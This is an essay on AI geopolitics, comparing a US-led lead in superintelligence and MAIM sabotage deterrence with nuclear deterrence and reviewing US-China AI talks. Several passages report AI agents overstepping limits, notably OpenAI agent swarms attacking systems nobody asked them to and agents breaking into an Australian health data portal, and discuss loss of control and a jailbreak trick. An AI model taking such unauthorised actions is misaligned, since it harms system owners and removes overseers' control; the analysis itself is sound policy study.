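Moscow had plenty of warning about China before the two countries signed a weapons agreement in 1957. Khrushchev reportedly said after returning from Beijing in 1954 that conflict with China was inevitable, though the source is a diplomat's memoir published four decades later. According to the Wilson Center, China's ambassador told a Soviet official in early 1955 that his country could lose 100 million people in an American nuclear attack and fight on. Khrushchev signed the agreement anyway. He needed Mao's support that year,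 and any trouble with a Chinese bomb would come later.

Reagan's officials were also well informed, at least about Pakistan's programme. A 1984 policy review described a choice between accepting the programme and ending the security relationship, and called either outcome a serious defeat. The officials accepted the programme to keep Pakistan's help in the war in Afghanistan. Better intelligence would probably not have changed either decision, because the leaders in both cases accepted a future danger in exchange for an immediate benefit.

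Acting on such warnings also carries risks for governments. The warnings about France in 1966 looked just as serious, and they turned out to be wrong. If the American government had treated de Gaulle as a future enemy, it might have turned him against the United States.

Even a small annual risk that an alliance will end becomes large over the lifetime of an arsenal. If, for illustration, that risk is 1 per cent, the alliance has about a 39 per cent chance of ending within 50 years. With three new nuclear-armed allies, the chance of losing at least one in that time is about 78 per cent if the risks are independent. A former ally need not become an enemy, but a government that arms several allies should probably plan for one of them to leave.

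### Allies' doubts about Washington

The risks would not be independent if the United States were the one to change. Defense One's *Why Trump’s Retreat from US Allies Could Have Nuclear Consequences* traces the allies' doubts partly to Donald Trump's hostility to "so-called allies". In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said that allies would "diversify to hedge against uncertainty". Dalton, who quotes him, thinks nuclear weapons could come to seem like one such hedge.

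An ally that builds a bomb because it fears abandonment is already moving away from its protector. Some of Chevreuil's interviewees therefore disliked the term "friendly proliferation", which they thought made a lasting change in the alliance sound harmless. Such an ally might keep its treaty with the United States but refuse American advice about when to use the weapons, since it built them in case the United States failed to defend it.

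The same doubt affects how Britain sees its reliance on American missiles. That reliance has helped keep the two countries close, but it also means that a hostile American president could leave Britain without a working deterrent after some years. France paid for its own missiles to avoid that risk.

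## The case for keeping the most powerful AI in the hands of allied democracies

The plan to keep the most powerful AI in the hands of allied democracies resembles the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 more than it resembles friendly proliferation. Advocates of a German or Japanese bomb want another friendly country to have nuclear weapons when rivals already have them. Supporters of allied control of AI start from a stronger position, because American companies already build the most capable systems, and these supporters want to keep and widen that lead.

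Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the argument at length in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Later that year, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to work with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in AI. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, was one of its four authors. The most prominent advocate today is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

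### From a lead to permanent rule

The argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual work. Aschenbrenner expects it to do decades of military research in a few years, and he uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how decisive such a lead could be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

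Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves very quickly. Whoever held that lead would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning they could impose their will on all others and keep that position. Aschenbrenner expects such an advantage to prevail even against a nuclear power, and Amodei thinks it might.

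The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 had already built its better weapons and trained people to use them, whereas a country with better AI would at first have only better designs. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in AI models becomes military domination, and why the argument leaves out manufacturing, energy and logistics. China is strong in all three. Aschenbrenner himself notes that in a decade it added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He expects robot factories to turn the designs into weapons, but the country would have to build those factories first, and a rival could catch up in the meantime.

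In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warns that AI's ability to improve AI could give the leader a runaway advantage. Suppose two countries each improve their AI by 1 unit a month, and one is six months ahead, a gap of 6 units. Then the leader's AI becomes good enough to take over the research, and its progress rises to 5 units a month. When the follower reaches the same point six months later, the leader has gained another 30 units, so the gap is now 30.

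But the leader is still only six months ahead, and the follower now speeds up too. A lead measured in months grows only if something else holds the follower back, such as a shortage of chips, and it shrinks if the follower can copy or steal the leader's work. The danger in this example is that the leader might use those six months, when the gap in ability is largest, to stop anyone from catching up.

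Finally, an autocracy that built the most powerful AI first could rule for a very long time. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse to shoot. Aschenbrenner thinks obedient robots would end the risk of coups and uprisings. Amodei adds that AI could read everybody's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government. Both conclude that democracies have to build it first. Aschenbrenner trusts democracies because they let people disagree and correct mistakes, and he says he does not rely on their having better values.

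### Why Amodei does not trust a balance

Amodei accepts part of the case for a balance. He thinks only comparably powerful AI could stop a hostile country's drones and cyberattacks, so a country without it would be almost defenceless. He doubts that a balance would last if the leading country's advantage can keep growing. Even if it did last, he writes, each power could repress its own people, as the rival empires do in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The citizens would have no powerful AI of their own to resist with.

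Waltz's theory is about whether states attack each other, so it does not address this problem. The nuclear balance protected the Soviet government from invasion, but it did not protect the people that government imprisoned. The government eventually fell, despite having thousands of warheads, because its own citizens and officials stopped supporting it. Amodei fears that AI would make such support unnecessary.

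It is less clear that an allied lead would help people living under autocracies. Amodei hopes that a dominant coalition of democracies could contain autocracies and limit their abuses. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal that guarantees noninterference in its affairs, which would leave people in China in roughly the same position as a balance would. To do more for them, the allies would have to coerce a nuclear-armed government over how it treats its own population. Amodei's objection to a balance is a good one, but it applies almost as strongly to Aschenbrenner's proposed deal.

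### The lead Anthropic wants and the lead there is

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible futures. In the one the company wants, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, and China does not match that year's best American models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, China is only a few months behind and puts its AI to use faster. The paper describes a continuing contest rather than the race with a final winner that Aschenbrenner describes.

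Anthropic expects chips to determine which future comes about. It cites an estimate that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones partly by smuggling chips and using data centres abroad. They also use distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic wants the US government to stop these practices and to promote American AI in other countries.

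The current American lead over China is shorter than Anthropic wants. Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. In May, his company had said the lead was "at least several months". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei says. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he particularly doubts that China would push the technology much further if it caught up. A country can stay six months behind by copying and still need much longer to make the next advance itself.

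These are judgements by people with strong views on the subject, and "rarely more than" describes the top of a range. The United States is probably between a few months and a year ahead. The lead Anthropic wants would be at least as long as the longest Amodei now thinks likely, and could be twice as long.

Anthropic would also make money from much of what it recommends. Limits on distillation would protect its products, chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, and promoting American AI would bring it customers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. The sale in November raised a record $81 billion.

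The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had already accused an Anthropic co-founder of using fear to capture regulation. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the accusation but judged that the company's leaders believe what they say. Anthropic has also turned away some business. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on its behalf that it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese owners in September 2025. All this is a good reason to compare Anthropic's account of China with other people's, though it doesn't settle whether the argument is right.

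### Who the allied side is

The phrase "allied democracies" overstates how widely control would be shared in the future Anthropic wants, because every leading AI company would be in the United States. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands supply essential chips and machinery but would not have a leading model of their own. They would be in a weaker position than Britain, which relies on American missiles to carry its nuclear weapons, because a government that rents AI from an American data centre could lose access within hours. De Gaulle objected to a similar dependence on the United States for nuclear protection.

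Control of AI within the United States is also uncertain. Amodei ranks the actors he fears most in this order: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. Democracies normally rely on soldiers and officials to refuse illegal orders, but with AI, a handful of people might be able to run a drone army or a surveillance system without their cooperation. A president could also use AI to find out who voted against him, which he could not do with a nuclear weapon.

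Amodei would let democracies use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He thinks the American constitution would probably let the government record conversations in public places. This mattered little when nobody could listen to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out which citizens are loyal. He therefore supports new laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment. He is less strict about autonomous weapons, because democracies may need them against an enemy that has them.

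A dispute in early 2026 tested some of these limits. Anthropic had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

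Each side had a reasonable point. Voters did not choose Amodei, and it would be strange for a private company to decide how an elected government may defend the country. But if the law does not yet address what AI can do, a promise to use it only lawfully gives people little protection. Both parties to the dispute are on the allied side, and they disagreed about the same uses of AI that Amodei thinks could make a country stop being a democracy.

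So advocates who prefer democracies to China also have to say whether the president, Congress, the courts or the companies should control the technology, and what happens when they disagree. Amodei thinks they should all restrain one another, which means he relies on a balance of power within the United States even though he distrusts one between countries.

### Whether the winner would be safe

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the dangers of AI, calls the allied strategy a delusion in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). In a race between the United States and China, he writes, "the only winners will be machines." If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, a democracy will be no more able to control it than a dictator.

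Scott Sagan's worry about nuclear accidents also applied to friendly governments, but such an accident would usually destroy one place, while Tegmark worries about losing everything. If Tegmark is right, the character of whoever controls the AI matters only after someone has solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend.

Anthropic argues that American companies are at least more careful than Chinese ones. It cites a finding that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. In an American government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But these figures mostly concern misuse by people, and American companies have lost control of their systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*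 (September 2026), Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

The usual reply to Tegmark is that a lead gives the leading country time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner says that a country two months ahead would have no time to spare and would keep racing, while one two years ahead could stop for six months at a critical point. Amodei describes the lead as a buffer that democracies can use to build AI more carefully.

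In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. That is at least as long as the whole American lead, and two years would use up even the largest lead Anthropic hopes for. To gain that much time and stay ahead, the United States would also have to slow China, either by denying it chips or by agreement, and Amodei wants to try both.

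The lead also belongs to the country as a whole, but individual companies decide whether to give some of it up by slowing down. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that a company that waits loses customers, investors and researchers to its American rivals. OpenAI's safety rules allow the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar protections. A law could solve this by slowing every American company at once, but Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that Trump opposed a slowdown in September and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

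Anthropic has since provided a small test of the idea. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic would use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

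The AI Futures Project, a research group that wants the United States and China to pause together, estimated how much such measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results, all of them very uncertain:

| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
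| 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; nearly all office work: about 4 weeks |
| The same wait, but 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; nearly all office work: about 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law to impose the longer one on every leading American developer. Lifland thinks the estimate for the six-week delay is slightly too low. Even so, the delay slows Anthropic by less than half of the six weeks, because its other research continues in the meantime. For the same reason, the delay probably reduces the lead over China only slightly.

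The main benefit of the delay may come from how Anthropic uses the time. If better security stops a foreign government from stealing the finished model, it could preserve months of lead. Outsiders will find this hard to judge. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic's October share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month.

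A six-week delay by one company therefore only weakly supports the claim that a lead improves safety. The longer waiting period supports it better, because the United States could probably spare a few months even now. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If so, no lead that anyone expects will be long enough, and Tegmark's objection stands unless China slows down too.

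### Bargaining from strength

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win the race to superintelligence. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence in exchange for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference. He thinks an earlier treaty would collapse because either side could gain a decisive advantage by cheating for a few months. Anthropic similarly expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large.

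Aschenbrenner says this approach worked with nuclear weapons, when the United States offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for not building the bomb. But the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan in 1946, when the American lead was greatest. The treaty that limited the spread of the bomb came more than twenty years later, when the Soviet Union had a large arsenal and its own reasons to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The precedent suggests that two armed rivals can agree to restrain everyone else, but it does not show that a leader can persuade its main rival to accept second place.

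China would also have little reason to trust the offer. If the United States had a decisive advantage, nobody could punish it for breaking its promise. Chinese leaders who expected this might prefer to act before the lead became decisive, and Aschenbrenner admits that they might try to sabotage American AI projects. Some writers want to use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, in a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

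In an early reaction, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Niels Bohr had warned that Moscow would react similarly to a late offer on the atomic bomb.

An advocate can answer that a moderate lead would let the allies bargain without letting them dominate. A government that is clearly behind may accept terms that an equal would refuse. But Anthropic's target of a 12-to-24-month lead falls largely within the range that Aschenbrenner considers decisive. Even if Anthropic wants the lead only to negotiate safety rules, a Chinese official who believed Aschenbrenner would have good reason to try to stop the United States from getting it.

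## The case for a balance between rival AI powers

A country that fears a rival's superintelligence may be able to protect itself by wrecking the rival's project, without having to build its own first. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. Schmidt had co-written a call for democracies to lead in AI only the year before.

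They called the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics. Like Leopold Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate even nuclear powers. Other governments could not rely on its promise to use the technology peacefully. But they could sabotage the project before it succeeded, by anything from covert interference to open attack, because advanced AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to protect. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to seek sole control.

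Hendrycks and his co-authors expected states to drift into this situation anyway and wanted to make it less dangerous. They proposed that governments tell each other what would provoke sabotage, begin any sabotage with mild measures, and build data centres far from cities. Governments would also let rivals see enough to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service.

### Stopping a project instead of punishing an attack

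The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being struck first. But MAIM threatens a preventive attack to stop a capability before it exists, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison has become less encouraging since they made it in September 2025, because another war has left inspectors knowing less about what Iran has.

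MAIM also relies on a balance in rivals' ability to stop each other, not on arming both sides equally. Russia, which is weak in AI, could still take part if it could disrupt other countries' projects. MAIM depends on AI projects being unable to survive an attack, whereas Kenneth Waltz wanted rivals to have nuclear weapons that could survive one.

Sabotage has to be much more reliable than nuclear retaliation to deter anyone. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a government and the project costs 10. If s is the chance that rivals stop the project, it is worth pursuing as long as

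(1 − s) × 100 > 10

so rivals need at least a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. A nuclear threat can deter at 1 per cent, because the attacker could lose far more than it hoped to gain.

Within days of the proposal, RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised this problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that a government that gives up its project loses about as much as one that carries on and suffers sabotage, so it may decide to carry on. Their main point was that threats of sabotage are a poor foundation for stability, since they might fail to deter a determined rival and could start a conflict based on bad intelligence.

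Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every attempt. A government that expects sabotage must spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. If protection raised the project's cost from 10 to 30, a 70 per cent chance of successful sabotage would be enough to deter the government. They add that a government which fortifies its project and refuses to negotiate reveals its intentions, so its rivals could justify stronger measures. These are fair points, but the sabotage still has to work most of the time.

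### Observing a rival's progress

Governments can sabotage a dangerous project only if they notice it in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that they often won't notice. They can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms, which are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than comparable American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

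A government can overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress in AI. American officials might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a new design that put China far ahead. At least a dozen American companies are developing advanced models, some at several sites, so Chinese intelligence has a lot to watch. American intelligence has a similar problem in China, where companies are probably harder to penetrate. Either government could also spread false information to make its own progress look slower than it is.

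Spying creates a further difficulty, because a spy close enough to a project to see whether it is dangerous can probably steal from it as well. A government therefore has good reason to keep out even the spies whose reports would reassure its rival.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor observation makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They are partly right, because governments will spy on each other and may panic either way. But MAIM also encourages them to prepare sabotage and to regard it as legitimate, which makes a false alarm more likely to end in an attack.

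The argument that AI projects would be hard to hide is stronger. The largest data centres use so much power and give off so much heat that a government could not easily put them underground. Spreading the work over many sites or moving it into protected ones would take time and money, and a rival might catch up meanwhile. The argument weakens if developers learn to train powerful models with less computing power. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI could help inspectors in that case, but Arnold points out that the necessary tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late.

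Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that people who prefer MAIM to an American race might want companies to stop short of the strongest possible security, so that rivals can see what they are doing. Anthropic says it is using its six-week delay partly to make its next model harder to steal. People who want a long American lead should welcome that, but supporters of MAIM might worry that it makes China more nervous.

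### Where the line is

Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states draw the line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems, and deter each other from crossing it. They think this is the most likely way for a small lead to become decisive and for the developer to lose control of its AI. Losing control would endanger even the developer's allies, so MAIM does not depend on the leading country being trustworthy.

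A government could hand a little more of its research over to AI each month without giving its rivals a clear moment to object. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* judges the proposal by conditions from deterrence theory, including a clearly communicated red line and a believable commitment to respond, and concludes that MAIM falls short. David Abecassis, who wrote it, also thinks that once AI does all the research, superintelligence could follow within days or weeks, too soon for rivals to react.

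Hendrycks and Khoja expect that last stage to take months or years, in line with most projections. If it went faster, they say, states could agree on an earlier line and enforce it with inspections. They also say a line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have said they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

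The grid is a weaker example than it looks, because rivals may have left it alone for other reasons. Everyone would also notice if the grid failed, whereas two governments could look at the same AI laboratory and honestly disagree about whether its staff still directed the research.

### Acting on an uncertain warning

Suppose a government sees signs that a rival is close to a breakthrough. It can sabotage the project now or wait for better information. Let f be the chance that the alarm is false, and w the chance that a real breakthrough will be impossible to stop by the time the facts are clear. Let L be the loss if the rival alone gets superintelligence, and A the loss from sabotage, including any retaliation.

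If sabotage always works, acting now costs A. Waiting costs nothing if the alarm is false. If the alarm is real, the government either loses L or sabotages the project later at cost A. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

(1 − f) × (w × L + (1 − w) × A)

With invented values of 100 for L and 30 for A, waiting costs the following:

| Chance of a false alarm (f) | w = 20% | w = 50% | w = 90% |
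|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.6 | 58.5 | 83.7 |
| 50% | 22.0 | 32.5 | 46.5 |
| 80% | 8.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |

Acting now always means a loss of 30, so the government should act wherever the figure for waiting is higher. When the alarm is as likely to be false as true, the decision depends on how much time there is. If w is 20 per cent, the government should act only when the chance of a false alarm is below about 32 per cent. If w is 90 per cent, that threshold rises to about 68 per cent, so the government should sometimes attack even when the alarm is probably false. Faster AI progress can therefore cause mistaken attacks even if the spying is no worse.

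If fear of nuclear war raises A to 80 and w is still 90 per cent, the government should act only when the chance of a false alarm is below about 18 per cent. That makes mistaken attacks rarer, but a rival that knows this can push ahead and expect the government to hesitate. Unreliable sabotage also favours waiting. With A back at 30, a 50 per cent success rate and a 50 per cent chance of a false alarm, the expected loss is 55 if the government acts and 49 if it waits.

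Mild measures have the opposite effect. Suppose the first step does only 5 units of harm and still stops the project. If w is 50 per cent, the government should take that step even when the alarm is 90 per cent likely to be false. Starting gently, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, would make each mistake less harmful but could lead to many more of them.

The calculation also leaves out what the rival might do. Arnold describes how each government might expect the other to attack if it suspected a breakthrough, and so decide to attack first. Both could decide this even if neither was close to superintelligence.

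### Sabotage between nuclear states

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries bombed their nuclear facilities, but a Chinese attack on American data centres would be an attack on a nuclear power. Delaney thinks China may hold back for this reason. The data centres also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so the United States might see an attack on them as the start of a larger attack.

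Rehman and his co-authors called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that rivals who sabotaged it would be defending themselves. They expect other governments to accept this once they understand the danger, just as they came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. But the state that suffers the sabotage decides whether to retaliate, and it may believe it was only doing research.

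Peter Wildeford, who worked with Delaney on an earlier critique, doubts that MAIM can work as nuclear deterrence does. His *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* questions whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since their AI systems are probably only months apart. Delaney's own essay argues that even superintelligence might fail to disable all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney also objected that the victim of sabotage might not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it doesn't need to know, because the risk of losing the project deters it either way. But they also want early sabotage to warn the victim that it has crossed a line, and it would be hard for the victim to respond to a warning without knowing who sent it.

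Delaney has tried to estimate how likely MAIM is to work in practice, taking the United States as the leader and China as the country threatening sabotage:

| Condition | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China acts, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

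Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. They are one researcher's judgements, and raising all three to 80 per cent would double the result to 51 per cent. Delaney says whether MAIM is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely people are to solve alignment without a long delay, and how a future under American dominance would compare with one shared with China. Somebody who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one.

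Two of the RAND analysts have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also favour resilience, which they think would discourage conflict over AI without disrupting American progress. They draw inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

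This is close to Waltz's advice to build forces that can survive an attack. But unlike a nuclear force, which can only retaliate after an attack, an AI project that survives one can go on to win. If a lead in superintelligence is decisive, making the leader's project harder to stop could frighten its rivals into attacking early. Otherwise, resilience looks much better than MAIM, because nobody needs to sabotage anything.

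### What the United States and China have agreed

The easiest way to check an alarming report about a rival is to ask the rival. The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California in 2023. When officials met again in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Interest in talks revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals with its ability to break into computer systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

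Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have since discussed AI in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The results differ a good deal in how firmly anyone recorded them:

| Date (2026) | Understanding | Record |
|---|---|---|
| September | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Written statements by both governments |
| September | A future channel for communicating about AI incidents | Written statements by both governments |
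| November | AI should always remain under human control | Chinese written account of what Xi told Trump |
| November | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's spoken remarks |
| November | Humans should take part in military decisions that use AI | Spoken remarks by Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary |

The American and Chinese texts from September nearly match. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents the Chinese one alongside it. The White House wrote that the leaders had also agreed to replace "AI" with Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI". Both governments promised to set up the incident channel but did not say that it already exists.

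The United States and China have not said what would count as an incident under their planned AI incident channel, or who would answer a call. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who says each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Triolo thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason to notify. OpenAI agents have already broken into an Australian government health data portal. A researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* says that if something similar happened between the United States and China, it is unclear how either could convince the other that it was not a deliberate attack.

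A working channel would help with accidents of that kind, but it would help less with a suspected breakthrough, which is the case MAIM addresses. A government that had made a breakthrough would have strong reasons to deny it, and the AI passages of the September texts don't provide for inspections that could check the denial.

The November claims are harder to assess. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced the guardrails at a press briefing on 20 November, but gave no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, but it does not show that Trump agreed.

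Bessent gave two versions of the military understanding in the same interview. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The second version would allow AI to act alone in smaller operations. No written statement released after the talks includes either version, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government had explained by 28 November how the arrangement would work.

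Even a firm promise on military decisions would not limit who builds superintelligence. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the relationship may not allow much more than the modest results of September, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Without one, each government would have to judge the other's progress mainly through its own intelligence agencies.

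## How AI differs from nuclear weapons as an object of deterrence

A government that misjudged its rival's AI and lost the race to superintelligence would still have its nuclear weapons. If those weapons still protected it, losing would be bearable, and neither side would need to risk everything to win.

### Whether the loser could still retaliate

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would cancel that protection, and Amodei thinks it might. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes one of Aschenbrenner's reasons, that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

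The political scientist James Fearon doubts that a lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let a state overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people, but Fearon's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) deliberately extends the term to include superintelligence. The leading state would have to destroy the rival's nuclear forces before they could fire, or stop almost everything they fired. Destroying them would require hitting submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and buried stores at nearly the same time. Thousands of machines would have to work as planned in an attack that nobody can rehearse. Meanwhile, the rival could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and make some choices by coin toss, which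 no computer could predict.

Suppose AI gave an attacker a 99 per cent chance of destroying each warhead, independently of the others. On average about 44 of Russia's 4,400 usable warheads would survive, and about six of China's 620. But the attacker would have a 55 per cent chance of destroying all 60 of North Korea's. AI could therefore endanger small arsenals long before it endangered Russia's, and a country that had just built its first few bombs would be most vulnerable.

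The weak point is the assumption that submarines and trucks would fail independently. They hide in different ways, but both wait for orders from the same government, so an attack on the command system could disable them together. Fearon would protect that system with physical isolation and random codes printed on paper. He admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the command system, and adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in that case. He may be right, but some people who fear superintelligence expect it to have roughly those powers, so he leaves part of their case unanswered.

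Missile defence looks easier to get round. Fearon points out that a bomb can also be delivered by undersea drone or smuggled in, and that criminals already get huge quantities of drugs past governments determined to stop them. Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences.

Measures like these take time, and some would be dangerous. Scott Sagan's worries about accidents would apply especially to a bomb hidden in a foreign city. Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence could bring new risks as well as costs. If he is right, large nuclear powers will probably keep their deterrents, but in a less safe form.

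Their leaders also have to believe that the deterrents still work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) notes that military planners have long considered attacks meant to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces. A government whose rival had such plans and much better AI might assume the worst. Karl Mueller, one of the RAND analysts who criticised MAIM, argues in the same volume as Fearon that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what AI can do. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about two frightened governments in a crisis.

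### What a leader could gain without conquest

Nuclear weapons have never protected everything a government cares about. Waltz expected them to protect a country's territory and a few clearly vital interests, and Fearon agrees that the first state to use AGI effectively in battle might seize less important land even from a nuclear power. That state could also win markets and allies without fighting. North Korea's nuclear weapons deter invasion, but they have not made the country rich or influential.

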